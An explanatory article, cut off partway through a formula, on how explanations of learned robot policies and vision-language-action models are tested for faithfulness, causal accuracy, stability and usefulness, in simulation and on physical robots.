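# Testing explanations of robot learning: simulation, real hardware and the gap between them

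## How a learned robot policy is explained, and what counts as a test

In robot learning, a robot acquires its behaviour by training on data, rather than following rules an engineer wrote by hand, as older robots did. Training produces a policy, a program that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions. Policies can do things that are very hard to program directly, such as folding a shirt, but nobody wrote down why a policy closes a gripper at a given moment, and the cause is spread across a great many learned numbers. An explanation method produces a human-readable account of why a policy acted as it did or why it failed.

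### The policy and the missed bowl

A robot arm at a table, with a camera on a stand beside it, might be given the instruction "pick up the bowl". The arm reaches down, closes its gripper about three centimetres short of the rim, and rises without the bowl.

The policy behind that miss could have come from reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard set-up: at each step an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and training pushes the policy toward the largest total reward. Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, trained an arm to turn a lever with a simple reward of −1 at every step until the lever came within 0.025 radians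 of its target, and 0 from then on. In imitation learning, people supply the behaviour and training fits the policy to reproduce it. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, trained policies this way for tasks such as pushing a bowl of fake fruit across a table, using demonstrations in which a person steered the arms remotely.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, also require the model to generate the control commands itself, which excludes programs that read the instruction and choose from a set of ready-made skills. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists the usual parts: an encoder for the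 images, a backbone that processes images and text together, and an action head that turns the result into movement. Developers typically start with a backbone already trained on images and text, then train it further to imitate expert robot trajectories.

In this example, a mug stood just behind the bowl in every demonstration, and the policy learned to time its grip by the mug. On the morning of the miss, the camera had slipped on its mount, which made everything on the table appear a few centimetres closer to the arm than it was. In practice, nobody would know either fact at the outset.

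The habit with the mug is a known weakness of imitation, usually called causal confusion. *CIVIL* (2025) describes it with the objects swapped. A robot learning to make coffee always sees the cup beside a bowl, so it learns to find the cup by looking at the bowl. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) induces the problem deliberately by adding information about the previous action to the policy's input. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the classic case of a driving policy whose camera view includes the dashboard. The brake light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake in response to the light instead of the hazard that made the driver brake.

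### Four explanations of one miss

Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a stretch of behaviour, or one action. He also separates policies that are readable by design from post-hoc methods, which developers apply to unreadable policies after training. Explaining the miss requires an account of a single event. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, treat such an account as the answer to someone's "why" question, and note that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". For a miss, it nearly always means "how come?".

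**Feature attribution** gives each input a number for its share in the output. The policy for the arm in Remman and Lekkas's experiment has 20 inputs, including joint angles and the lever's position, and four outputs. One output opens the gripper when it is zero or above and closes it when it is negative. Suppose the bowl policy has a similar gripper output that averages 0.2 and is −0.6 when the gripper closes. An attribution divides the difference of −0.8 among the inputs, perhaps giving −0.5 to the image patch containing the mug, −0.2 to the height of the wrist and −0.1 to the rest.

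*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts two versions of the popular Shapley attributions, which treat correlated inputs differently. The interventional version measures how the output would change if one input alone took a baseline value. Since the policy ignores the bowl, the bowl's attribution is zero. The conditional version measures how observing that input changes the expected output. The bowl and mug always stood together, so the bowl's position predicts when the gripper closes, and its attribution is not zero. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the two versions depends on the application. The interventional version is the natural choice for asking why this policy closed its gripper.

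**A causal account** describes the failure in terms of causes and effects in the task. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) distinguishes accounts that cover only the steps a robot went through from accounts that also include actions it could have taken but did not. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) built a contrastive account for stacking cubes. They randomly varied the cubes' offsets, drop height and colours in simulation, then used the outcomes to learn a network of which variables affect success. After a failure, a search changes one variable at a time until it reaches the nearest setting for which the network predicts success. The difference between that setting and the failed one becomes the explanation. For the bowl, it might be "The grasp failed because the gripper closed too far in front of the rim." The network models only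 the task, not the policy.

**Named internal features** come from looking inside the model while it runs. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the fact that parts of a VLA's internal activity can be written as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, each of which favours certain words in the model's vocabulary. When a vector's top words share a theme, they name the vector after it, for example "slow" or "up". Other researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. In the bowl example, researchers might find that a feature associated with "grasp" and "hold" became active half a second before the gripper reached the rim. They can then test whether the feature affects behaviour as predicted by steering, which means changing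 the internal activity while the model runs. If it does, suppressing the feature should keep the gripper open longer.

**Written reasoning** is text that the policy generates before it acts. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models that produce a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, followed by a path for the car. A robot arm's policy might write, "The bowl is directly below the gripper. Close the gripper." Some policies produce estimates instead of sentences. *LM-X* (2026), for instance, attaches estimates of progress, upcoming events and uncertainty to every action.

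### Four questions a test can ask

All four explanations could appear on a screen beside the failed arm, and all four would look reasonable. A test has to ask something more definite:

1. Is the explanation faithful to the policy?
2. Does it identify the true cause in the world?
3. Is it stable when conditions barely change?
4. Does it help a person decide better?

Similar distinctions are common elsewhere in explainable AI. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) divides explanation quality into twelve properties, and treats agreement with the model and agreement with what people already believe as separate properties to measure. With robots, it is hard to avoid also asking about the physical world, because an arm can miss for reasons outside its policy.

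**Faithfulness** is how far an explanation reflects the process that produced the action. The arm's written reasoning is plausible and matches what the gripper did, but it is unfaithful because the mug determined when the gripper closed and the text never mentions a mug. Foutter and colleagues argue that a robot's reasoning can improve performance and agree with the action at every step, even when a different process produces the action. Their strict standard is interventional. If the text is changed to "keep lowering the arm" and the gripper closes anyway, the text did not cause it to close. *LM-X* describes its own readings as explicit but not proven causes of the action. Attributions can be tested in a similar way, by blanking out the mug in the image and checking whether the gripper closes at a different moment.

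None of these checks is conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no, because any readable explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere.

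An explanation can be faithful to the policy without identifying **the true cause in the world**. An attribution that puts most of the weight on the mug is faithful, but removing the mug would not bring a technician any closer to a working robot. Straightening the camera would fix the grasp with the mug still in place. The causal account, that the gripper closed too far in front of the rim, is true, but it would be equally true of any other policy whose gripper closed there, so we learn nothing from it about how this one works. It is also shallow, because it doesn't explain why the gripper closed there. In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's method, the experimenter chooses the variables beforehand, so the search can't identify camera angle as a cause unless it is on the list.

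Scoring an explanation on this question requires ground truth, the known correct answer. The cleanest way to get it is to cause the fault deliberately. For example, a researcher can tilt the camera and then check whether the explanation identifies the camera as the problem. This method isn't available for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against scoring faithfulness with human labels, because people label what the model ought to have used. For methods that output a warning score for failure, the usual measure is AUROC, which rates how well the warning score separates failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

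A **stability** test checks whether an explanation stays similar when the input and the robot's behavior barely change. Suppose an arm repeats a failed grasp under slightly dimmer light. The gripper closes at the same spot and misses by the same margin, but the attribution shifts to the edge of the table. This is suspicious under an assumption stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. The assumption could be wrong here, since the policy may really have switched cues when the light changed. Passing the test also proves little, because a robot that printed "I misjudged the distance" after every failure would pass without explaining anything.

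Whether an explanation **helps a person** depends on who that person is. Sakai and Nagai distinguish explanations for experts debugging a model from those for people who live or work alongside a robot. The attribution could be very useful to the engineer who must retrain the bowl policy but useless to an operator deciding whether to let the arm try again.

An unfaithful explanation can also help people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Similarly, if the robot arm's text were long and detailed before good grasps of the bowl and short before bad ones, an operator could learn to press stop when the text was short. A study that measured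 only the operator's decisions would correctly show that the text was useful, even if it was unfaithful.

### Simulators, rollouts and the loop

A simulator is a program that approximates what would happen to a robot and its surroundings, and what the robot's sensors would register. The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical world in dynamics, sensing, timing and scene. For the bowl, contact matters most. Real materials deform and slip, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how simulators use simplified models of contact and friction to save computation. As a result, a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the table. The paper distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference |J_sim − J_real| between one policy's expected total reward in simulation and in reality. A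 robust policy can have a small performance gap despite a considerable reality gap.

A rollout is one attempt by a robot at a task, from start to success, failure or time limit. A simulator can replay the attempt that missed the bowl from exactly the same state with one thing changed, such as removing the mug or straightening the camera. Kress-Gazit and colleagues stress that this is impossible on hardware, where the best substitute is to match starting conditions closely, for instance by laying a reference image over the live view. *CLIFT* (2026) also matches starting conditions, using the same fixed set of layouts for every model, and scores each rollout as success or failure against a criterion set for the task. Scoring also needs care, because observers can disagree. When three of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down,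 two judged it a failure and one a success.

In a closed-loop test, the robot executes the policy's actions, which affect what it senses next. In an open-loop test, researchers record or score the policy's outputs without executing them, often by feeding in a recording of someone else doing the task well. The difference matters as soon as the policy makes a mistake. If the bowl policy is given a recording of a successful grasp and outputs "close" too early, the next frames still show the gripper open and descending, and the policy's remaining outputs may look fine. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) gives this as a reason why error on recorded demonstrations can be a poor guide to success in use, since after one substantial deviation the later frames may show situations the policy would never have reached. An explanation computed on those frames may be faithful to the policy's response to the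 recording, but it concerns events that would not have happened.

### What "tested on a real robot" can mean

In a hardware test, a physical robot supplies the data or carries out the actions. This definition is broad, and papers use "tested on a real robot" to mean at least three different things.

Saying that an explanation was tested on a real robot may mean that it was computed from real data. Remman and Lekkas ran their lever policy on a physical arm for five episodes, then computed attributions for one episode using the other four as reference data. The sensor readings reflected real friction and noise, but the explanations were computed afterwards, so whether they were right had no effect on how the arm moved.

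A test may mean executed actions, where the robot acts on the intervention that the explanation suggests. Häon and colleagues did this in one of their two tests on a physical arm. They amplified features associated with "low" or "high", let the arm carry out the steered actions, and measured how high it lifted a toy penguin. In their other test, of "slow" and "fast", the computer calculated the steered actions at each step, but the arm executed only the unsteered ones. That test was open-loop with respect to steering, although a real arm was moving throughout.

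It may also mean a demonstration, in which a physical robot produces an explanation for an audience or a video and nobody scores it. This shows that the software runs on the robot. One paper can contain more than one of the three. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro ran 180 stacking trials on each of two robots to check whether their simulation-trained network carried over to real cubes, which tested the network's predictions. If a real robot then reports that the upper cube was "stacked too high", that is a demonstration of the method, unless someone also checks that the height caused the failure.

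Literature reviews tend to use coarser categories. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) codes the environment of each study as simulation, real world or both. An attribution computed from an arm's log files and a steering test that moved the arm could therefore both be coded as "real world".

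## How much work stays in simulation, and what simulators make possible

Research on explaining robots has a reputation for relying on simulators, and a review by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues supports this. They began with 803 search results and kept 22 papers, published between 2018 and 2023. They classified 18 of the 22 as using only simulation, three as using only a physical robot and one as using both. They suggest that a lack of space and hardware may push researchers toward simulators, and that restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed.

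The 82% figure is a weak guide to learned policies, though. Many of the 22 papers explain planners or turn a robot's log files into sentences, and only two have reinforcement learning in their titles. Half of the papers propose no way to evaluate their explanations.

A survey by Saulières instead sorts more than 250 papers by type of explanation, and many of the early examples come from games. One method replaces a trained agent with a decision tree that researchers can check for properties such as never losing at Pong. Games have no physical counterpart, so researchers could not have tested these explanations on hardware.

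*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simple split between "simulation" and "real world" with a six-level scale. Level 0 means that researchers validated a method only in simulation. Level 1 covers limited laboratory conditions, level 2 diverse laboratory conditions, level 3 confined real-world conditions and level 4 diverse real-world conditions. Level 5 is a commercial product. The survey deliberately looks for real-world successes, so we can't use it to estimate what share of work stays at level 0. The scale rates learned behaviour rather than explanations, but if we apply it to explanations, the hardware tests described below belong at about level 1, with one robot at one table.

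### Recent work on VLAs

Work on VLAs is only partly confined to simulation. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compare seven studies, including their own, that change a VLA's internal activity. Six of the seven used a physical robot. Häon and colleagues used a UR5 arm, and Swann and colleagues (2026) used the DROID platform, a standard arm-and-camera setup. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues also used a physical robot in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They found that simple linear methods could read action-related features accurately from one VLA but poorly from another.

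The imbalance is in the amount of evidence. The table shows the scale of a sample of four papers from 2026: Grant and colleagues' study; *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues); *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown); and *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do).

| Work | Policies | Simulated benchmarks | Simulated rollouts | Physical trials |
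|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Five VLAs and one policy without language | LIBERO, MetaWorld, SimplerEnv, ALOHA | Over 420,000 | 409 on a UR10e arm |
| Jin and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5 | LIBERO | 2,000 per policy to record activity, and up to 23,200 to test single features | Mobile ALOHA arm, with 10 trials per condition in one of two tests |
| Rogers and colleagues | OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 500, plus 3,509 restarted partway through | None |
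| Mai and colleagues | Seven, including π0.5 | LIBERO, RoboTwin2.0 | 2,000 on LIBERO for most policies | None |

We calculated the figure of 23,200 rollouts from Jin and colleagues' main experiment, which ran five rollouts on each of 40 tasks for every feature they switched off. It is an upper limit because some features appear on more than one of their lists. Grant and colleagues ran 409 trials on the arm: 210 to measure its normal success, 149 to test their main intervention and its controls, and 50 with a displaced object. They ran about a thousand simulated rollouts for each physical trial.

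### What a simulator makes possible

Simulators are most clearly useful for experiments that need to return to exactly the same moment many times. Rogers and colleagues asked whether a VLA's internal activity can be used to predict failure early enough to act on it. They ran OpenVLA, an open seven-billion-parameter VLA, on ten long household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. It succeeded in 51.6% of 500 rollouts. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the policy's internal activity over the previous 40 steps.

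A warning is of little use if the robot can no longer recover. To find out when each failure became inevitable, Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states from 51 failed rollouts and let the policy, OpenVLA, try again, usually four times from each state. They added some randomness to its actions because otherwise it would have repeated the same failure. They used the share of attempts that succeeded to estimate how recoverable each state was, and defined the point of no return as the earliest tested state from which that share stayed at or below 0.1. The method works because OpenVLA uses only the current image and the instruction, so restoring the simulator restores everything its next action depends on.

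Before the point of no return, the classifier separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. At a low alarm threshold, it caught 88% of failures in time but raised an alarm in 64% of successful rollouts. At a high threshold, it caught 33% of failures in time and raised an alarm in 14% of successful rollouts. To repeat this on hardware, somebody would have to put the arm and a half-tipped moka pot back in the same position thousands of times.

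Even with perfect resets, the estimates are rough. With four attempts per state, a measured recoverability of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.70. Attempts that restart late often fail only because time runs out. The method also measures only whether OpenVLA could recover, and another policy might do better from the same state. Rogers and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to look for explanations of the failures, and find one feature that is strongly active almost only in failed rollouts, often while the arm sits nearly still beside its target. They treat such features as markers of failure rather than causes.

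Simulators also supply exact labels. A simulator stores the position of every object, so Mai and colleagues could measure progress as the target object's initial distance from its goal minus its final distance. They also measured how far the policy moved objects it should have left alone. VLA-JEPA and π0.5 had similar success rates (97.1% and 96.6%), but π0.5 moved those objects about seven times as far. This difference matters when testing the explanation that a policy "picks out the right object". On their physical arm, Grant and colleagues had to estimate object movement from video with tracking software.

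Researchers can also read contact directly from a simulator, but they don't always use it. Jin and colleagues detect important moments from the arm's motion alone. They acknowledge that their method would miss an object slipping in the gripper if the arm's path stayed the same.

A third advantage is that researchers can change one thing in the scene and keep the rest fixed. This became important well before VLAs, in work on agents that play Atari games. Researchers had been explaining these agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested explanations based on these maps by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, one popular explanation was that agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the wall of bricks. Someone who had watched only normal play would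 have had no reason to doubt this, but when the researchers mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel appeared elsewhere, the highlighting did not reliably follow it. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but poor at confirming them.

To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers often switch it off and see what fails. When Grant and colleagues set any single layer of a VLA called X-VLA to zero, its success rate fell to 0%. When Jin and colleagues switched off one feature in π0.5, the simulated arm became unstable and flailed until time ran out. In a simulator, such a failure takes a few minutes of computing. On their physical robot, Jin and colleagues limited the strength of every intervention because large, sudden motions could endanger the robot and people nearby.

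Shared benchmarks let one group check another's findings. All four papers in the table use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. Grant et al. and Jin et al. both replaced OpenVLA's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and both found that the robot almost completely stopped working, except when they did this at the last layer. Both groups attribute this to the way OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 discrete bins. A small error can make it choose the wrong bin, and the errors accumulate.

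Studies that use the same benchmark also miss the same failures. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which moves the objects in LIBERO's tasks slightly. OpenVLA's success rate then falls to 0%, and π0.5's falls from more than 90% to at most 38%. An explanation that holds across all of LIBERO may therefore apply only when objects are where they were in training.

Finally, simulators make it practical to run many more trials. If each of Grant and colleagues' 420,000 simulated rollouts took one minute on a physical arm, a single arm would need 7,000 hours, or about 290 days without a pause, plus time to put the objects back and repair the gripper. At the same pace, their 409 physical trials would take less than seven hours.

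The saving comes from running many simulations in parallel, unattended. Grant and colleagues used roughly 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, including autoencoder training, or about a minute and a half of processor time per rollout. High rollout counts can also be misleading. In some of their comparisons, each figure is based on 500 rollouts, but all 50 rollouts of a task start from the same layout, so the 500 cover only ten arrangements of objects.

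### Playing one task's activity into another

Grant and colleagues start from the brittleness that LIBERO-PRO exposes. A VLA that reliably puts a can of soup into a basket may drop the can outside if somebody moves the basket five centimetres. Either the policy tries to locate the basket and fails, or it repeats a movement toward the basket's old position. Steering a single feature can't easily distinguish these explanations, because each object was paired with its location in training.

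The test is to record the policy's internal activity during a successful rollout of task A, then write that activity into the policy while it faces the scene and instruction for task B. At each time step t, the intervention replaces H_t, the activity at a chosen layer, with the H_t recorded in task A. In π0.5, the main intervention targets the action expert, a separate part of the network that serves as its action head. The policy might look for a suitable object in scene B if it used the recorded activity as a general idea of the task, whereas a stored path would take it to where the objects in scene A had been.

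To score the outcome, they compare the robot's action a with the actions a_A and a_B that it would normally take in the two tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two actions point in the same direction. The override rate is the share of cases in which Δ is positive, excluding near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. For π0.5, the rate was 99.6% over 1,968 pairings, and success at task B fell to 2.6%.

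Among the other policies, the rate was 99.8% for X-VLA on LIBERO, 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs), 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Some of these numbers depend heavily on the scoring. For X-VLA, 60% of steps were near-ties. For GR00T, the rate drops to 6.7% if the comparison uses the gripper's velocity instead of the action. ACT, the policy without language, was meant as a control, but the intervention had no effect on it, so it provides no evidence either way.

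Two checks support the claim that the recording's content matters. Random activity of the same magnitude disrupted π0.5 but produced an override rate of 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Grant and colleagues also blended recorded and live activity, and found that 4 of 35 rollouts followed task A when a quarter of the blend was recorded, compared with 34 of 35 when half was. However, in an experiment on the amount of training data, the override rate was 100% but a shuffled control still scored between 70% and 83%, so a high rate doesn't require an intact recording.

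A larger problem limits what the main result can show. Grant and colleagues overwrite the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert. They report that this reproduces the original action exactly if the random noise used to generate actions also matches. At full strength, then, the intervention comes close to playing back recorded motor commands, which would move the robot to the same coordinates whether or not the policy that produced them was using visual information about the objects.

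Tests on the physical arm support the same conclusion. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, using 335 demonstrations, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They then swapped activity between two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The arm carried out the injected task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with 1 of 97 control trials. In the weaker direction, the arm always reached for the toy but sometimes failed to grip it. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was there.

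Without the injection, however, the same policy reached for the object in its new position, so its normal behaviour did respond to what the cameras showed. The experiment shows that activity late in the network specifies a particular path and that somebody with access to that activity can redirect the robot, but it doesn't show that the policy ignores object positions without the injection. The benchmark results with moved objects are better evidence that policies ignore object positions, but they come from policies trained on LIBERO, not from the one on the arm.

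The physical arm also revealed a flaw in the simulated experiments. π0.5 generates each action by refining random noise. In the simulated runs, Grant and colleagues had not used the same noise in the recording and the new rollout. On the arm, the mismatch visibly weakened the effect and distorted the gripper commands, so they corrected it. Their simulated score did not show the problem because it compares only the direction of actions, while a physical arm's movement also depends on their size.

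The study also tested π0.5 with different instructions. When the instruction was empty, its success fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks that share one scene, where only the instruction identifies the goal, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene reveals more about the goal. When the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, π0.5 still did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts. Yet a simple classifier identified the type of instruction from the policy's internal activity with over 99% accuracy. Explanations based on internal activity can therefore mislead, because information can be easy to decode without having much influence on what the robot does.

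Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and found a similar problem. π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time. An autoencoder that used the average activity over those 50 actions could account for more than 95% of the variation in what it was trained to reconstruct. But when they put its reconstruction back into the policy, the success rate was 3%, compared with 81% for an autoencoder that handled each action separately, a difference that only closed-loop rollouts could reveal.

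Little of this strictly requires a simulator. Recording and injecting activity requires access to the network, and the researchers did both on the real arm. They needed simulation to cover six policies and dozens of tasks, score results automatically and disable one layer after another. The simulator would also have let them shift the entire scene, including the robot, but they did not run this test. It would show whether the stored path is tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace or to positions relative to the scene.

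### Choosing which features to test

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features, and testing each one takes many rollouts. To choose which ones to test, Jin and colleagues proposed that features that matter should change during important events in the task, such as a grasp or a release.

The method first reduces the arm's path to the fewest keyframes that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path. It then groups similar keyframes from different rollouts of the same task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time elapsed. Groups that occur in at least half of the rollouts count as events. The method scores each feature by how closely its activity around an event resembles a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. It needs no human labels, and the events don't depend on the features they are used to judge.

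Jin and colleagues switched off one high-scoring feature at a time, left the rest of the policy's activity unchanged, and measured how often the robot still succeeded. For comparison, they did the same with features highly active near events, features highly active throughout the task, and features chosen at random.

The method worked in OpenVLA, where switching off features chosen by events lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%. The rate stayed above 63% when the features were chosen by either of the two rankings based on high activity, and switching off random features had no noticeable effect.

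The results for π0.5 were very different. In the vision-language backbone, switching off single features lowered success by less than three percentage points on average, whichever ranking they came from. In the action expert, switching off features from any of the three rankings lowered success from 96.4% to between 0% and about 15%, while random features mostly had a much smaller effect. Here the event scores gave no advantage over picking the most active features. The features also weren't specific to a task, since in both OpenVLA and the action expert, switching them off did about as much damage on a task that hadn't been used to choose them. They are important to the policy in general, but they do little to explain a particular action.

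Gentler interventions were more informative. When Jin and colleagues amplified single features in the action expert by 50%, the simulated arm lifted a bowl about 6 centimetres higher in one task and 7 in another, and every trial still succeeded. They measured each change against a rollout from the same starting state without the intervention, which again requires exact resets. However, one of the two features came from the random selection, so finding it did not require the event ranking.

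For the hardware test, they instructed a Mobile ALOHA arm to approach either red or yellow poker-style chips. They trained new autoencoders on activity recorded from the physical robot, so this step needed no simulator. Suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the arm farther from the chips named in the instruction, while the effects in earlier layers were noisier. They did not reliably control which colour the arm approached. They also tried the steering method of Häon and colleagues on the same robot, with ten trials per condition, and its effects overlapped with those of random vectors.

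Jin and colleagues needed the simulator mainly for the search, which involved switching off hundreds of features with unknown effects. Finding keyframes requires only the arm's position, which a physical robot also records. They could choose a cautious range of strengths for the physical arm only because they had already seen which strengths made the simulated arm collapse.

### A policy trained on real robots, tested in a simulated factory

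The policies in these LIBERO experiments had been trained on simulated demonstrations, so the simulator was their normal environment. In *Beyond performance*, by contrast, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) placed Octo, a general-purpose policy trained on data from real robots, in a simulated industrial setting. They did so because factories have little training data of their own and a simulator is a safe place to find out what a new policy will do.

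Octo performed much worse in the simulator, even though the task and the images differed only slightly from what it was used to. To explain this, Kube and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influence a network's output. They concluded that Octo had trouble generalising to new visual conditions and connecting words in the instruction to objects in the scene.

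Two causes could produce the same failure. Octo may rely on fragile visual cues that would also make it fail in a real factory. Or the simulated textures and lighting may cause the failure, and Octo would work well at a real workbench. A heat map computed on simulated images can faithfully show what Octo responded to in those images, but it doesn't show which cause produced the failure.

Simulation is still the right setting for some questions about such a policy. If a company plans to adapt Octo using simulated data, its engineers need to understand how Octo responds to simulated images. If they want to know why Octo fails on the factory floor, they also need to check the simulator. They can rebuild, in simulation, a physical scene in which Octo is known to succeed. If Octo fails in the replica, the simulator is contributing to the failure, and any explanation drawn from the replica is partly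 an explanation of the simulator. They can also photograph the real workbench and see whether the heat map highlights the same objects as it does in the simulated version.

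## Why an explanation can change when the policy moves to a real robot

The same difficulty arises in the more common direction, when developers train a policy in a simulator and then move it to a physical robot. An engineer may explain the policy in the simulator, explain it again on the robot and get a different answer. The first explanation may have been wrong. The policy may also behave differently on the robot, in which case the explanation should change. Or the policy may behave as it did before, and only the data used to calculate the explanation has changed.

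A benchmark in simulation can predict which policy will do best on a real robot without predicting which attempts will fail, and people usually want explanations of particular failures. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares five policies on the same 45 layouts of objects in simulation and on a physical arm. All five succeeded more often in simulation, and their ranking was the same in both settings, but individual attempts were less predictable. One of the five, an agent that calls a learned policy named Galaxea 0.5 to do its grasping, failed on two layouts in simulation that Galaxea 0.5 solved by itself, and on five such layouts on the physical arm.

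### What can change

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into dynamics, perception and sensing, actuation and control, and system design. They define the dynamics gap as the average difference between the next states that the simulator and the real world produce from the same state and action. The perception gap is the average difference between simulated and real sensor readings in the same state. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) instead sorts the differences by whether they affect the policy's observation, its action, the next state or the reward. The gap can affect an explanation in at least five ways.

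One reason an explanation can change is that the policy itself has changed. Developers often train a policy further on data from the new robot to make up for whatever the simulator got wrong in any of the four areas. This changes the policy's learned numbers, so the explanations from before and after describe two different programs. The bowl policy might time its grip by the mug before this extra training and by the bowl afterwards, if the new demonstrations include tables without a mug.

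The perception gap means that the same policy can receive different inputs on a real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many simulators add simple random noise of a fixed size to sensor readings. Real noise depends on lighting, temperature and motion, and an error in one reading tends to persist in the next. Real sensors also drift, and their readings arrive late. If the camera image arrives a tenth of a second after the joint angles, the policy combines an old view of the bowl with the current position of the arm, and an attribution to the image refers to an outdated scene. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists delay, lighting and sensor noise among the differences that make VLAs perform worse on real robots. *Position* (2026), which argues that robots should keep learning after deployment, points out that hardware wears and new objects appear, so the differences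 also grow over time.

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, imitated some of these changes in simulation. They trained policies to move a Fetch robot's arm to a red ball using a camera. Under normal conditions, all the policies succeeded at least 98% of the time. When the researchers moved the camera 20 centimetres, no group of policies succeeded more than about 15% of the time. When they dimmed the main light, policies trained on a single set of colours and textures succeeded 33% to 47% of the time, compared with 89% to 98% for policies trained on randomly varied ones.

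Third, the reference data can change. Many explanation methods compare the current input with a typical one, and what is typical depends on where the data came from. Every part of the gap affects this data, including system design. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that exact resets can put a simulated robot in situations that a physical one never encounters, and these can end up in the simulator's reference data.

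Fourth, the labels given to a policy's internal features may stop fitting. Dai and colleagues also trained policies for a Jaco arm, and those trained without random colours reached the red ball in 99.5% of attempts. Adding a red cube cut this to about 26%, while adding a blue ball cut it only to between 72% and 91%. The researchers concluded that these policies mainly looked for large red areas. Someone who had studied the policies in the original scene could easily have labelled an internal feature "target" when the right label was "red". Both labels fit equally well as long as nothing else in view is red, which is likely in a simulation with few objects. This is again a perception gap, caused by how little the simulated scene contains.

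Finally, the dynamics and actuation gaps can cause the same intervention to have different physical effects. Simulated motors usually respond immediately and in proportion to the command, while real motors lag. Aljalbout and colleagues also describe layers of control software between the policy and the motor that filter commands or limit how fast they can change, often in firmware that users can't inspect. Suppose steering a "fast" feature doubles the speed that the policy requests, but a safety limit already caps the arm's speed. The arm moves exactly as before, so a researcher who watched only the arm would conclude that the feature does nothing, even though it influences the policy as predicted. Near zero speed, a small change in the command can instead have a large effect, because a motor may not respond to very small commands and a slight reduction in the requested speed can stop the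 arm.

### How reference data can reverse an attribution

The effect of reference data is easiest to see in the formula for Shapley values, the attributions that Remman and Lekkas used for their lever policy. Let N be the set of a policy's n inputs, and let v(S) be the action we would expect if we knew only the inputs in a subset S. The attribution for input i is

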